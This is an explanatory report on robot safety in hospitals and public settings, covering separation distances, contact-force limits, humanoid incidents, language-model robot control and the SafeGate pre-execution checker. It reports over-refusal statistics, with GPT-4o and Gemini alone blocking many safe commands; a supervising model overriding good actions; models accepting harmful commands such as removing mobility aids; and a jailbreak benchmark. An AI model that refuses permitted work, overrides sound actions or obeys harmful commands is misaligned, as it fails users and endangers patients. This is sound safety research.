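The first three terms are the distances the person and the robot move. If the robot takes a time T_r to react and then T_s to stop, a person approaching at speed v_h covers S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s). The robot, moving at speed v_r, covers S_r = v_r T_r before braking and S_s = v_r T_s/2 while braking at constant deceleration. C is the intrusion distance, which allows for a hand or arm reaching in before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* treats the error in a robot arm's position, typically 0.1 millimetres, as negligible. The person's position is much less certain because of the scanner's low resolution and errors in aligning its data.

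Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.0. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, and the margins come to 0.2 metres:

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person, during reaction and stopping | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot, during reaction | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot, while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.15 m |
| Margins | C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.20 m |
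| Total | | 1.09 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the total distance. An extra 0.2 seconds of delay raises the total to 1.61 metres, because the person and the robot keep approaching each other at full speed and close another (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.2 = 0.52 metres.

The fetching robot is slower, at 0.5 metres per second, but it needs more room because it brakes at only 1 metre per second squared and takes 0.5 seconds to stop. With the same reaction time and margins, the required distance is 1.34 metres. A wet floor that halves the robot's deceleration increases this to 2.26 metres. The minimum of 17.5 centimetres in its hazard analysis includes only the robot's own movement, so it protects only someone standing still.

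Several modest changes in a robot's performance can add up to a large increase in the distance it must keep from people. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a robot that needs 1.90 metres of separation under its original conditions. If its reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, its deceleration falls from 2.0 to 1.2 metres per second squared and its position error grows by 10 centimetres, it needs about 2.86 metres. The weaker braking accounts for 70 of the extra 96 centimetres. The robot has to keep measuring its braking, because relying on the original figure would let people come almost a metre too close.

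The result also depends on how fast the designer assumes people move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes people move at 0.8 metres per second near a small robot arm because the workspace is small. With the paper's other values and constant deceleration, that gives about 35 centimetres. The standard for placing protective equipment uses 1.6 metres per second for walking, which would give 53 centimetres. It uses 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand, which seems more relevant to someone working beside a robot arm.

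A robot doesn't have to stop whenever someone comes near. In the factory cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when a person enters the inner field, at distance d₀, and runs at full speed when nobody is within the outer one, at d₁. In between, it multiplies its speed by

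s(d) = (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀).

For the fetching robot on a dry floor, d₀ = 0.4 metres and d₁ = 1.4 metres would satisfy the separation formula at every speed. But a nurse passing 0.6 metres away would slow the robot to 0.1 metres per second, and in a busy corridor it would spend much of the day moving very slowly.

Predicting which way people are going can recover some of that time. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calculates the smallest distance between person and robot over the robot's whole stopping path. Suppose the fetching robot is following a patient who walks away from it at 0.3 metres per second. If the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes, the gap shrinks by only 4 centimetres before growing again. The risk is that the patient stops or turns round. The method assumes that a person's acceleration stays constant during the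 stop, which describes walking fairly well but stumbling poorly.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

People and robots in a corridor will sometimes touch, so designers also use a second method, called power and force limiting, which limits how hard the contact can be. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive its speed limit from a simple collision model. In the model, a robot with effective mass m_R moves at speed v towards a body part with effective mass m_H, and the tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. Effective mass is the inertia that takes part in the impact, which for an arm depends on its posture.

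The spring reaches its greatest compression when both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed as m_R v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost by then is ½μv², where

μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H)

is the reduced mass. That energy is now in the tissue, which stores F²/2k when the force is F. Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed for a force limit F:

v = F/√(μk).

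Whether the robot bounces off afterwards makes no difference to the limit, because the force has already peaked.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the ISO/TS 15066 values for twelve body regions. For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons, the stiffness 25 newtons per millimetre and the effective mass 40 kilograms. The force limit applies to sustained contact and is twice as high for contacts shorter than half a second. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for integrating industrial robots, adopted the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged.

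Suppose the moving parts of the fetching robot's arm weigh 16 kilograms and it carries a 2-kilogram box. ISO/TS 15066 estimates the effective mass as half the moving mass plus the load, which gives 10 kilograms. For a nurse who is free to step back, μ = 10 × 40/50 = 8 kilograms, so

v = 280/√(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 metres per second.

If she is standing against a wall, her chest can't move away. For a trapped body part, Zanella and colleagues advise applying the sustained limit and treating the part as infinitely heavy, which makes μ equal to the robot's effective mass. The permissible speed then drops to 0.28 metres per second. The same method gives the other rows below, in which the base weighs 60 kilograms with its load.

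| Contact | Force limit | Stiffness | Reduced mass | Highest speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arm, chest, free to move | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 8 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| Arm, chest, against a wall | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 10 kg | 0.28 m/s |
| Arm, face, against a headboard | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 10 kg | 0.08 m/s |
| Bare base, lower leg | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 33 kg | 0.18 m/s |
| Base with soft bumper, lower leg | 260 N | 4.6 N/mm | 33 kg | 0.66 m/s |

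The soft bumper makes a bigger difference than any of the software. Foam with a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre, in series with the leg, lowers the combined stiffness to 4.6, so the base can drive at its normal 0.5 metres per second. At that speed a collision would compress the foam by about 4 centimetres. At the 2 metres per second that the unit error produced, the force would be about 780 newtons, three times the limit, and the foam would need to be nearly 16 centimetres thick to avoid bottoming out.

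Trapping matters for other robots too. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) reports calculated speed limits for two commercial arms in contact with a person's hand. The limits were 0.26 and 0.32 metres per second when the hand was free to move, and half that when the arm might press it against a table.

The formula has two weak points. The first is the estimate of effective mass. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the "half the moving mass" rule was often too cautious but did not account for hazardous effects in some postures. For example, an arm pushing along its own length can present far more inertia than the same arm swinging sideways. The second is that v is the relative speed. A nurse who walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 metres per second exceeds the limit by herself, and the planner cannot prevent that. Padding would help, as would folding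 the arm away while the robot drives.

### Where the limits come from

The force limits are based on measurements of pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), reports that the association's research institute developed requirements for workplaces with collaborative robots and published them as a recommendation, which ISO/TS 15066 later adopted.

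According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the specification does not allow unintended contact to exceed the onset of pain. However, Zimmermann (2024), in *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*, says the limits are based on the 75th percentile of the pain threshold. Taken literally, that means three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the permitted load. A later experiment, reported in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, also found that pain began below the specification's limits, while the most that people could bear was above them. Very few of the people who reached that maximum had even minor bruises. The limits therefore probably protect healthy adults from injury, but many people will find a permitted contact painful.

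Many people in a hospital are not healthy adults. The tests included no children, and a frail patient may bruise or fall at a load that would barely affect a factory worker. The collision formula also leaves out injuries from hitting the ground after a collision. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) cites crash-dummy tests with service robots and small vehicles that predicted severe head injuries when a pedestrian hit the ground after the first impact.

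Sharp objects need separate treatment because injury depends on pressure as well as force. If a pressure limit applies, halving the contact area halves the allowed force and therefore the allowed speed. A needle can pierce skin with very little force, so no practical speed limit makes an exposed needle safe. The fetching robot should carry sharps in a closed box.

The limits also don't cover psychological harm. *Design Principles for Safe Human Robot Collaboration* (Tomidei, Guertler and colleagues, 2024) found that the standards deal almost exclusively with physical wellbeing and give little space to stress or fatigue. Fear can lead to physical injury. Hamad and colleagues describe experiments in which unexpected robot movements made people jerk involuntarily, which is dangerous for someone holding a syringe. The participants quickly got used to the robot, and ward staff probably would too,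 but it would be unfamiliar to each new patient.

The industrial limits may not formally apply to a hospital robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which covers industrial robots, excludes healthcare and service robots. A draft revision of the service-robot standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), focuses on non-industrial and non-medical settings. A robot that carries linen is clearly a service robot, but one that hands medicines to patients is harder to classify. The hospital can use the industrial limits as a starting point, but it would have to justify them for its own patients.

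### When stopping is dangerous

Both methods rely on the robot being safe once it has stopped. This is nearly always true of the fetching robot, but it could, for example, stop in a lift doorway during a fire, or its brakes could lock while its arm is pinning someone's hand against a bed rail. Staff therefore need a way to move the arm by hand after an emergency stop.

Emergency stops pose a more basic problem for a humanoid that balances on two legs, because it falls over if it loses power while walking. A Stop Category 0 emergency stop removes power from the motors immediately, while in Category 1 the machine first brakes under power and then switches off. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this problem the fail-passive gap, because conventional machine safety relies on the machine being harmless without power.

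A team at Siemens built a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres for a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid that weighs about 35 kilograms. A light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, guards the open side. When someone breaks a beam, a safety controller sends a wireless stop command, and the robot's own balancing software stops it while keeping it upright.

Detecting the person and delivering the command took at most about 0.12 seconds in normal operation. The robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, depending partly on where it was in its stride. Braking too hard can make it fall. It can slow quickly with both feet down, but it usually has to finish the step if one foot is in the air.

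With the normal wireless delay, the team puts the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, during which a walking person covers 1.8 metres. The connection's watchdog timer can take up to 192 milliseconds to register a lost link, which raises the total to about 1.27 seconds and the distance to 2.0 metres. Both distances are longer than the short side of the cell, even before adding the robot's own steps towards the curtain.

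The researchers also interrupted communications in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot stopped within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out a fall in as many as one stop in five. The two power switches in a conventional Siemens emergency stop have an estimated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours, but nobody has such a figure for the G1's balancing software.

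Keeping the power on is also dangerous, because the stop command goes to the software that moves the legs, and if that software malfunctions, the robot may keep kicking. Cutting the power would end the kicking but drop the robot on whoever is next to it. An 80-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres up would release about 700 joules in a fall, roughly 450 times the energy that the contact limit allows for the chest. The person would absorb only part of that energy, but even a small part would be far above the limit.

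Whether to cut a robot's power or try a controlled stop first depends on where people are. If everyone is further away than the robot is tall, cutting the power is safer. If someone is closer, it is worth trying a controlled stop first and cutting the power if that fails. Some makers are also trying to make falls less dangerous. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes an 80-kilogram model from the German company Neura Robotics that tries to recover its balance after a fault. If it can't, the company's founder says, it collapses onto itself.

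### Humanoids that hit people in 2026

Several humanoid robots struck or nearly struck people at public events in 2026. Makers told Mint that summer that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths. Most of these incidents have public video but no published investigation.

| Incident | What the reports describe | What is known about the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | A G1 lost its balance before an audience and struck a man in the face, drawing blood | No published finding |
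| March, Shanxi | A dancing G1 swung its arm and injured a child | No published finding |
| June, Xinjiang | A G1 kicked a small boy in the stomach; he was not seriously hurt | He leaned in during a programmed kick |
| September, China | A humanoid kicked at its operator twice and knocked the controller from his hands; nobody was hurt | None announced |

In the first case, a social media post offered a guess as an explanation, claiming that the robot's training had taught it to do whatever it took to stand up after a fall, and that it kicked the man while trying. Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) reproduces the post but reports that the robot hit the man while falling. The post's theory is plausible, since training can reward a robot for getting up without penalising it for hitting someone, but nobody has published logs that would confirm it.

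The Xinjiang case is clearer. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that the robot was performing a martial arts show at an amusement park and that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. In *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, Prada (2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, the robot performed its routine correctly, but nothing kept the child out of its reach. Even with perfect detection, a stop that takes 1.1 seconds would require the crowd to stand 1.8 metres beyond the reach of the robot's leg, so a fence would be simpler.

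Lim puts the force of the G1's kick at about 100 newtons. The industrial limit for an adult's abdomen is 110 newtons for sustained contact and 220 for brief contact, so the kick was within both limits by that estimate. Yet the boy doubled up in pain. Either 100 newtons is not the peak force of the impact, which seems likely for a fast-moving metal foot, or limits based on adults don't protect a small child, or both.

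In the September case, reported by Khaama Press, the operator stood next to the robot while controlling it remotely. The first kick missed him and the second hit the controller, which he had to pick up before he could regain control. The report does not mention a separate emergency stop. Whatever made the robot kick, the operator's means of stopping it was within the robot's reach. Having a second person at a safe distance with a stop button would have been a simple precaution.

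An Infobae round-up of such videos attributes most documented cases to software or calibration faults but cites no investigation of the humanoids. One case, from 2023, involves a factory robot that injured a Tesla engineer during programming work. In another, a G1 turned towards the front row while dancing and hit a child in the face. This may be the March incident again, so counting news reports is a poor way to estimate how often these robots hit people.

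An international standard for balancing robots is still in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says one is needed because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, the industrial-robot standards don't address the risks of moving around, and the service-robot standard doesn't cover factories. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, received formal approval in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it in May 2028. By June 2026 the text had reached the committee-draft stage, when national bodies comment on it.

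ISO's new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would not have applied to the incidents in the table. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. China's new standards recommend that humanoids move no faster than 0.5 metres per second near people, but that figure refers to walking speed, so it does not cover a robot that kicks while standing still.

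## Turning language instructions into robot actions

Speed and force limits restrict how the fetching robot moves, but not which object it fetches or for whom. A nurse specifies that in an ordinary sentence, which software must turn into motor commands. Large language models now do much of this work, sometimes together with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Either kind of model can misinterpret the request or the room. How easily anyone can catch the mistake depends on what passes between the model and the rest of the robot.

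### Three ways to connect a model to a robot

In the oldest design, a language model writes a plan and lower-level controllers carry it out. An early example is SayCan, which Google released in 2022. It has a fixed set of actions, such as "find an apple" and "go to the table", and uses a language model to estimate how likely each one is to advance the task (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*). A person or a program can read the steps before the robot moves.

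A model can also call functions in the robot's programming interface, as Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* demonstrates. Function calls can carry exact values, such as an object's number and a maximum grip force, which a checker can compare with a permitted range. Checking is harder when the model writes a whole program, because the program's calls may depend on sensor readings that don't exist yet.

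Other models, including VLAs and now some general-purpose models, output the movements themselves. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to. A guard can reject a position that is out of reach or a speed that is too high, but it can't determine from the numbers what the robot is reaching for. The VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) also outputs "thinking traces" in words. These may help an engineer understand a mistake, but a guard can't rely on them because nothing forces the movement to match the text.

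Here is what each design might produce when a nurse asks for a bottle:

| Design | Output | What a checker can inspect | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | "Go to the shelf, pick up the bottle, return" | Order of steps, forbidden steps | Which bottle, how hard to grip it |
| Function call | Pick up object 17 with at most 20 newtons | Object number, force, permissions | Whether object 17 really is saline |
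| Movement | Gripper to 42 cm forward, 15 cm left, 120 cm up | Reach, speed, force | Which object is there, and why the robot wants it |

Many robots combine these designs. In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz factories, a reasoning model tracked the workflow while a separate action model controlled a humanoid's arms and hands, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). This split gives engineers two places to check, one between the models and one between the action model and the motors.

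Speed limits what a large model can safely control. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports a simulated test by Nvidia in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and succeeded 66.3% of the time, but took about 18.6 seconds per decision. Two specialised robot models took milliseconds per decision but succeeded 36.8% and 28.0% of the time. When Astra instead worked through a continuous coding session, its success rate rose to 74.8%, but each successful task cost about $36 instead of $2.

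At half a metre per second, the fetching robot would travel more than 9 metres in 18.6 seconds. A model that slow can choose the bottle, but it can't stop the arm in time when someone reaches in. Faster controllers below it have to enforce the distance and contact limits, whatever the model outputs.

### Why harmless words can lead to harm

A text filter would allow the instruction "Bring the bottle from the shelf", but whether it is dangerous depends on the scene. The bottle may be hot from a steriliser or too heavy for the arm to hold at full stretch, or a patient may be sitting under the shelf. A filter that checks only the text can't detect any of these hazards. It can also block a routine instruction, such as "take the used needles to the disposal room", because the wording sounds alarming.

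A camera helps, but Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. The robot may have to touch the object to find out. It could lift the bottle a centimetre, measure the load on its motors, and put the bottle down if it is too heavy.

Many language models have had trouble even with requests that are dangerous as written. Azeem and colleagues gave several models unrestricted commands in text-based tests, and every model failed to meet basic safety requirements. The models accepted instructions that included taking away people's mobility aids. Newer models probably refuse more such instructions, but wording still matters. A model that refuses to steal a wheelchair might still remove it when told to "clear the corridor", leaving its owner stranded.

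In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of situation that are easy to miss. Some hazards come from a combination, such as hot soup and a bed table that a sleeping patient might knock. Others come from missing information, such as what a bottle contains. In the third kind, the robot finishes the job without incident but leaves a danger behind, for example by parking a linen trolley in front of a fire door.

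### Two bottles on one shelf

Suppose a nurse who is cleaning a wound asks a robot that fetches supplies to "bring the bottle from the shelf". Two white half-litre bottles on the storeroom shelf match the request, one containing sterile saline and the other a concentrated disinfectant that burns skin.

A language model with information about the wound will probably choose the saline. This use of context is an advantage over older software, which might have taken the nearer bottle. But a cleaner could use the same sentence to ask for the disinfectant, and the robot may not have identified the speaker.

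The robot should check how many objects match the instruction before it plans a route. If it finds two, it should identify both from their labels and the stock list and ask, "Saline or disinfectant?" Asking "left or right?" wouldn't help a nurse who can't see the shelf. If the answer is disinfectant, the robot also has to check that the person is allowed to receive it and that it has a closed box to carry it in.

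Asking too often burdens people, and a simple rule can account for this. If c is the burden of a question and L is the harm from a wrong choice, measured in the same units, the robot should ask when its probability of being wrong is greater than c/L. Suppose a question takes 15 seconds of the nurse's time and the hospital values the harm from a wrong bottle at one hour of staff time, which is surely too low for a chemical burn. The threshold is then 15/3,600, or about 0.4%, so a robot that is 95% sure should still ask. If the shelf held two identical boxes of gloves, either choice would be harmless and the robot should take one without asking.

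### Checking the request before the robot moves

Obi and colleagues built SafeGate, a system that can authorise a command, reject it or ask for more information. A language model first receives the command, a description of the scene, what is known about the person being served and what the robot can do. It then looks for four kinds of hazard at the levels of the task, the surroundings and the person, and lists any important facts that are missing.

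The software then matches each hazard to a human-written template that specifies how to prevent it. Ordinary code rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, asks a person if critical information is missing or a hazard has no template, and otherwise authorises the command. The same list of hazards therefore always produces the same decision, but the language model can still leave a hazard off the list.

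For an authorised command, SafeGate compiles the prevention conditions into a task safety contract. A contract for carrying the disinfectant might include these conditions:

| Condition | When SafeGate checks it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard | Before a particular action | Barcode matches the requested item before the gripper closes |
| Invariant | After every action | Bottle is upright with its cap on |
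| Abort condition | Before and after every action | A person is within 40 centimetres of the arm |

Before execution, the software predicts how each action in the plan will, in turn, change the scene. It tracks facts such as what the robot is holding, which objects are hot and how far away people are. If the plan still breaks the contract after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the command. During execution, it checks the real scene between actions and halts the robot if it finds a violation. The planner can't override the halt.

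Because these checks happen between actions, they could miss a person who steps in front of the arm halfway through a three-second movement. The robot still needs continuous separation monitoring. It also still needs its brake-release handle, so people can move it if SafeGate halts it in a doorway.

The researchers tested SafeGate on 230 synthetic commands covering manipulation, navigation and assistance. They compared it with two language models that made the decision in a single step, and with SELP and RoboGuard, earlier systems that check commands against constraints. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

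| System | Unsafe commands accepted, of 100 | Safe commands blocked, of 83 | Ambiguous commands it asked about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26 | 12 | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 | Cannot ask |

SafeGate blocked every unsafe command and only 7% of the safe ones, by far the best combination in the table. However, the request for a bottle is an ambiguous command, and SafeGate handled those worst of the three systems that can ask, deferring on 13 of 46 (28.3%). Obi and colleagues describe this as selective and say that SafeGate resolved other cases by reasoning, but they also say that its deferral behaviour needs further work.

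The better choice depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a ward makes 100 requests, 90 clear and safe and 10 ambiguous. At the rates in the table, SafeGate would hold up 6 or 7 of the clear requests and fail to ask about 7 of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o alone would hold up 43 clear requests and fail to ask about only one ambiguous one. Nurses would probably stop using the GPT-4o robot within a week, but the SafeGate robot would often guess which bottle they meant. The check for multiple matches should therefore be a fixed rule in ordinary code, which doesn't depend on a language model noticing the ambiguity.

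Zero errors in 100 commands is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The same team wrote the first templates and the benchmark, so SafeGate may do worse on requests from a real ward. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may well ask fewer unnecessary questions.

The researchers also ran 30 scenarios, all hazardous, in a household simulator. SafeGate blocked all 30 and RoboGuard allowed 28, but a system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score. The researchers tested the contracts on a real robot and found them useful, but reported no success rates. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the gate than for the contracts.

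### How newer models handle physical danger

A language model that has been told about a danger may still fail to make a robot avoid it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a simulated test in which nine models wrote and ran code to control a Unitree G1 humanoid. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that in a separate experiment, seven of the models broke a dish at least once, even though they had been told it was fragile. One of the seven was GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed best in the main test. Poor control of the hands may explain this better than poor judgement. In the main test, every model that got a box onto a shelf had the robot press it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers.

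*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer error of judgement with a real robot. The researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 steer a four-legged Unitree Go2 around an office, with a crosshair drawn on the robot's camera image. The model recognised a small rubbish bin but concluded that it was safe to continue because the bin was left of the crosshair. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which walked into it, caught a leg on it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. This was one of a small number of informal trials, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

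Google DeepMind has reported large improvements on its own safety tests. One of them, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, contains hundreds of commands that disguise unsafe requests, set in dozens of scenes. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model. But the test measures resistance to deliberate trickery, so it doesn't cover requests made in good faith, such as the nurse's request for a bottle.

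DeepMind also reports that its Gemini Robotics 2.5 system, which reviews the robot's reasoning while the robot acts, completed tasks safely 33% more often with obstacles nearby and 43% more often with people nearby. Infobae's article gives no underlying rates and doesn't specify whether the robots were real or simulated. If 43% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 60% to 86% or from 20% to 29%.

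### What task success leaves out

Robots can now do many individual tasks from instructions in ordinary language. In the Artificial Analysis test, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 simulated episodes across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All nine models tested walked the robot to its goal without disturbing any packages, but none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. In DeepMind's factory trial, a real Apollo 2 humanoid took metal brackets from bins and arranged them in trays with 96% success.

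Longer tasks are still difficult. *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese news article, reports that none of the nine models tested on Robots' Last Exam, a November 2026 benchmark, completed any of its 16 full workflows with a simulated two-armed robot. Claude Fable 5.2 did complete 46 of 80 separate steps when each began from a prepared state.

None of these success rates measures safety, because most of the criteria concern how the task ends. For example, Artificial Analysis counts the dishwasher task as a success if the dish is resting in the rack and the robot's hands are away from it. The episode would still count if the arm swung through a place where a person might stand. The plant-watering task does limit side effects, but it allows the robot to spill up to 20% of the water, so a robot that pours a litre could leave 200 millilitres on a hospital floor and still succeed.

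A robot that completes more tasks can also be more dangerous. For example, one robot might fail 40 times in 1,000 deliveries, always by stopping and calling for help, while another fails only 10 times but drops a bottle of disinfectant beside a patient each time. The second robot has the higher success rate, 99% compared with 96%, but no hospital should want it. A useful safety test would separately count collisions, spills, excessive forces and deliveries to the wrong person, including those that happen during tasks counted as successful.

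### Where to put the check

Restricting the robot to a short list of actions is the easiest safeguard to inspect. If the list has no throwing function, no instruction can make the robot throw a bottle. But the restriction can make the robot much less capable. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25% of the time on a simpler test when it had to choose from predefined motions, and 90% of the time on a harder test when it controlled the robot from camera images. The tests differ, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the restriction's effect, but it explains why developers want to give models more freedom. Even with a short list, the robot can still use permitted actions to deliver the wrong bottle.

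Checking plans against a model of the scene catches more of these errors, but only if the scene model is accurate and current. A person who was two metres away when the robot made its plan may be next to the shelf when the robot arrives.

Training safer judgement into the model can cover situations that nobody thought to list. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that stops a humanoid when a person is near and resumes once the area is clear. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures whether such a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. But it is hard to predict when learned judgement will fail. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the ability to stop when people approach as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It is a useful addition to the robot's other protections but shouldn't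 replace them.

Putting one model in charge of another can make performance worse. In simulated kitchen tasks, Berman and colleagues let language models accept, change or replace the movements that a VLA proposed. On tasks the VLA already knew, every combination did worse than the VLA alone. Claude Mythos Preview in particular lost points by overriding good proposals. But on three new tasks that the VLA couldn't complete, some of the supervising models helped. The experiment measured task success, but a safety supervisor could likewise interrupt good actions as well as bad ones.

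An objection to all these safeguards is that a check using the same perception as the planner will share its errors. If the camera software swaps the labels of the two bottles, the planner will choose the disinfectant, and a checker that uses those labels will confirm that it is saline. Asking the nurse won't help either, because if the nurse answers "saline", the robot will still pick up the disinfectant.

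Misleading perception caused an error in Berman and colleagues' office tests. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had to walk the Go2 to a table, but it mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and headed for the door until someone stopped the robot. A plan checker using the same image would also have found a table ahead. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* describes a more serious case in San Francisco, where a self-driving taxi dragged a pedestrian. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, and the planner then pulled over when it should have stayed still.

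The objection is right about perception errors, but a check can still catch reasoning errors. Suppose the fetching robot would bring the wrong bottle on 5% of trips, 3% because the model misjudges what the nurse wants and 2% because the camera software swaps the labels. A plan checker that catches 95% of the misjudgements but uses the same labels reduces the total to 0.15% + 2% = 2.15%. Even a perfect checker using those labels couldn't get the total below 2%. If a barcode scanner in the gripper also catches 99% of the swaps, the total falls to 0.15% + 0.02% = 0.17%.

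The second sensor has to fail in different circumstances from the first. A laser scanner would be a poor backup for the camera at the glass door because its beam can pass through glass, but an ultrasonic sensor would probably detect the door. The barcode scanner works in the storeroom because it doesn't depend on the bottle's shape or position. But the bottle may no longer contain what its label describes, so the hospital also needs a rule against refilling old bottles.

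## Connecting machines that were built separately

A robot can fetch the right bottle and keep its distance from nurses but still get stuck behind another maker's cleaning robot. Machines that were built separately can fail together in four ways. A machine can receive conflicting commands. Two machines can deadlock, each waiting for the other. Controllers can amplify one another's corrections through feedback. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several machines that engineers expected to fail independently.

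### Conflicting commands

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane bound for Brussels were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose units coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account, reconstructs the last minute from recordings:

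| Seconds before collision | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS alerts the Boeing crew to nearby traffic |
| 43 | Controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| About 35 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

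The Tupolev was already descending when the order to climb came from TCAS. The crew kept descending, although the copilot questioned this twice. The wording of their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. BFU found the international and national rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed these rules among the systemic causes.

In the control room, one controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work on the radar system had removed the on-screen conflict warning, and the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres were down for about eleven minutes. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through.

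Ladkin identifies a problem that better staffing would not have solved. His criterion requires everyone cooperating on a task to hold views of the world that don't contradict one another. TCAS is bound to violate it, because the controller still believes that both aircraft are at their assigned altitude until a crew reports otherwise. The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller tells them, unless doing so is too dangerous, and that aircraft send TCAS orders to the ground automatically.

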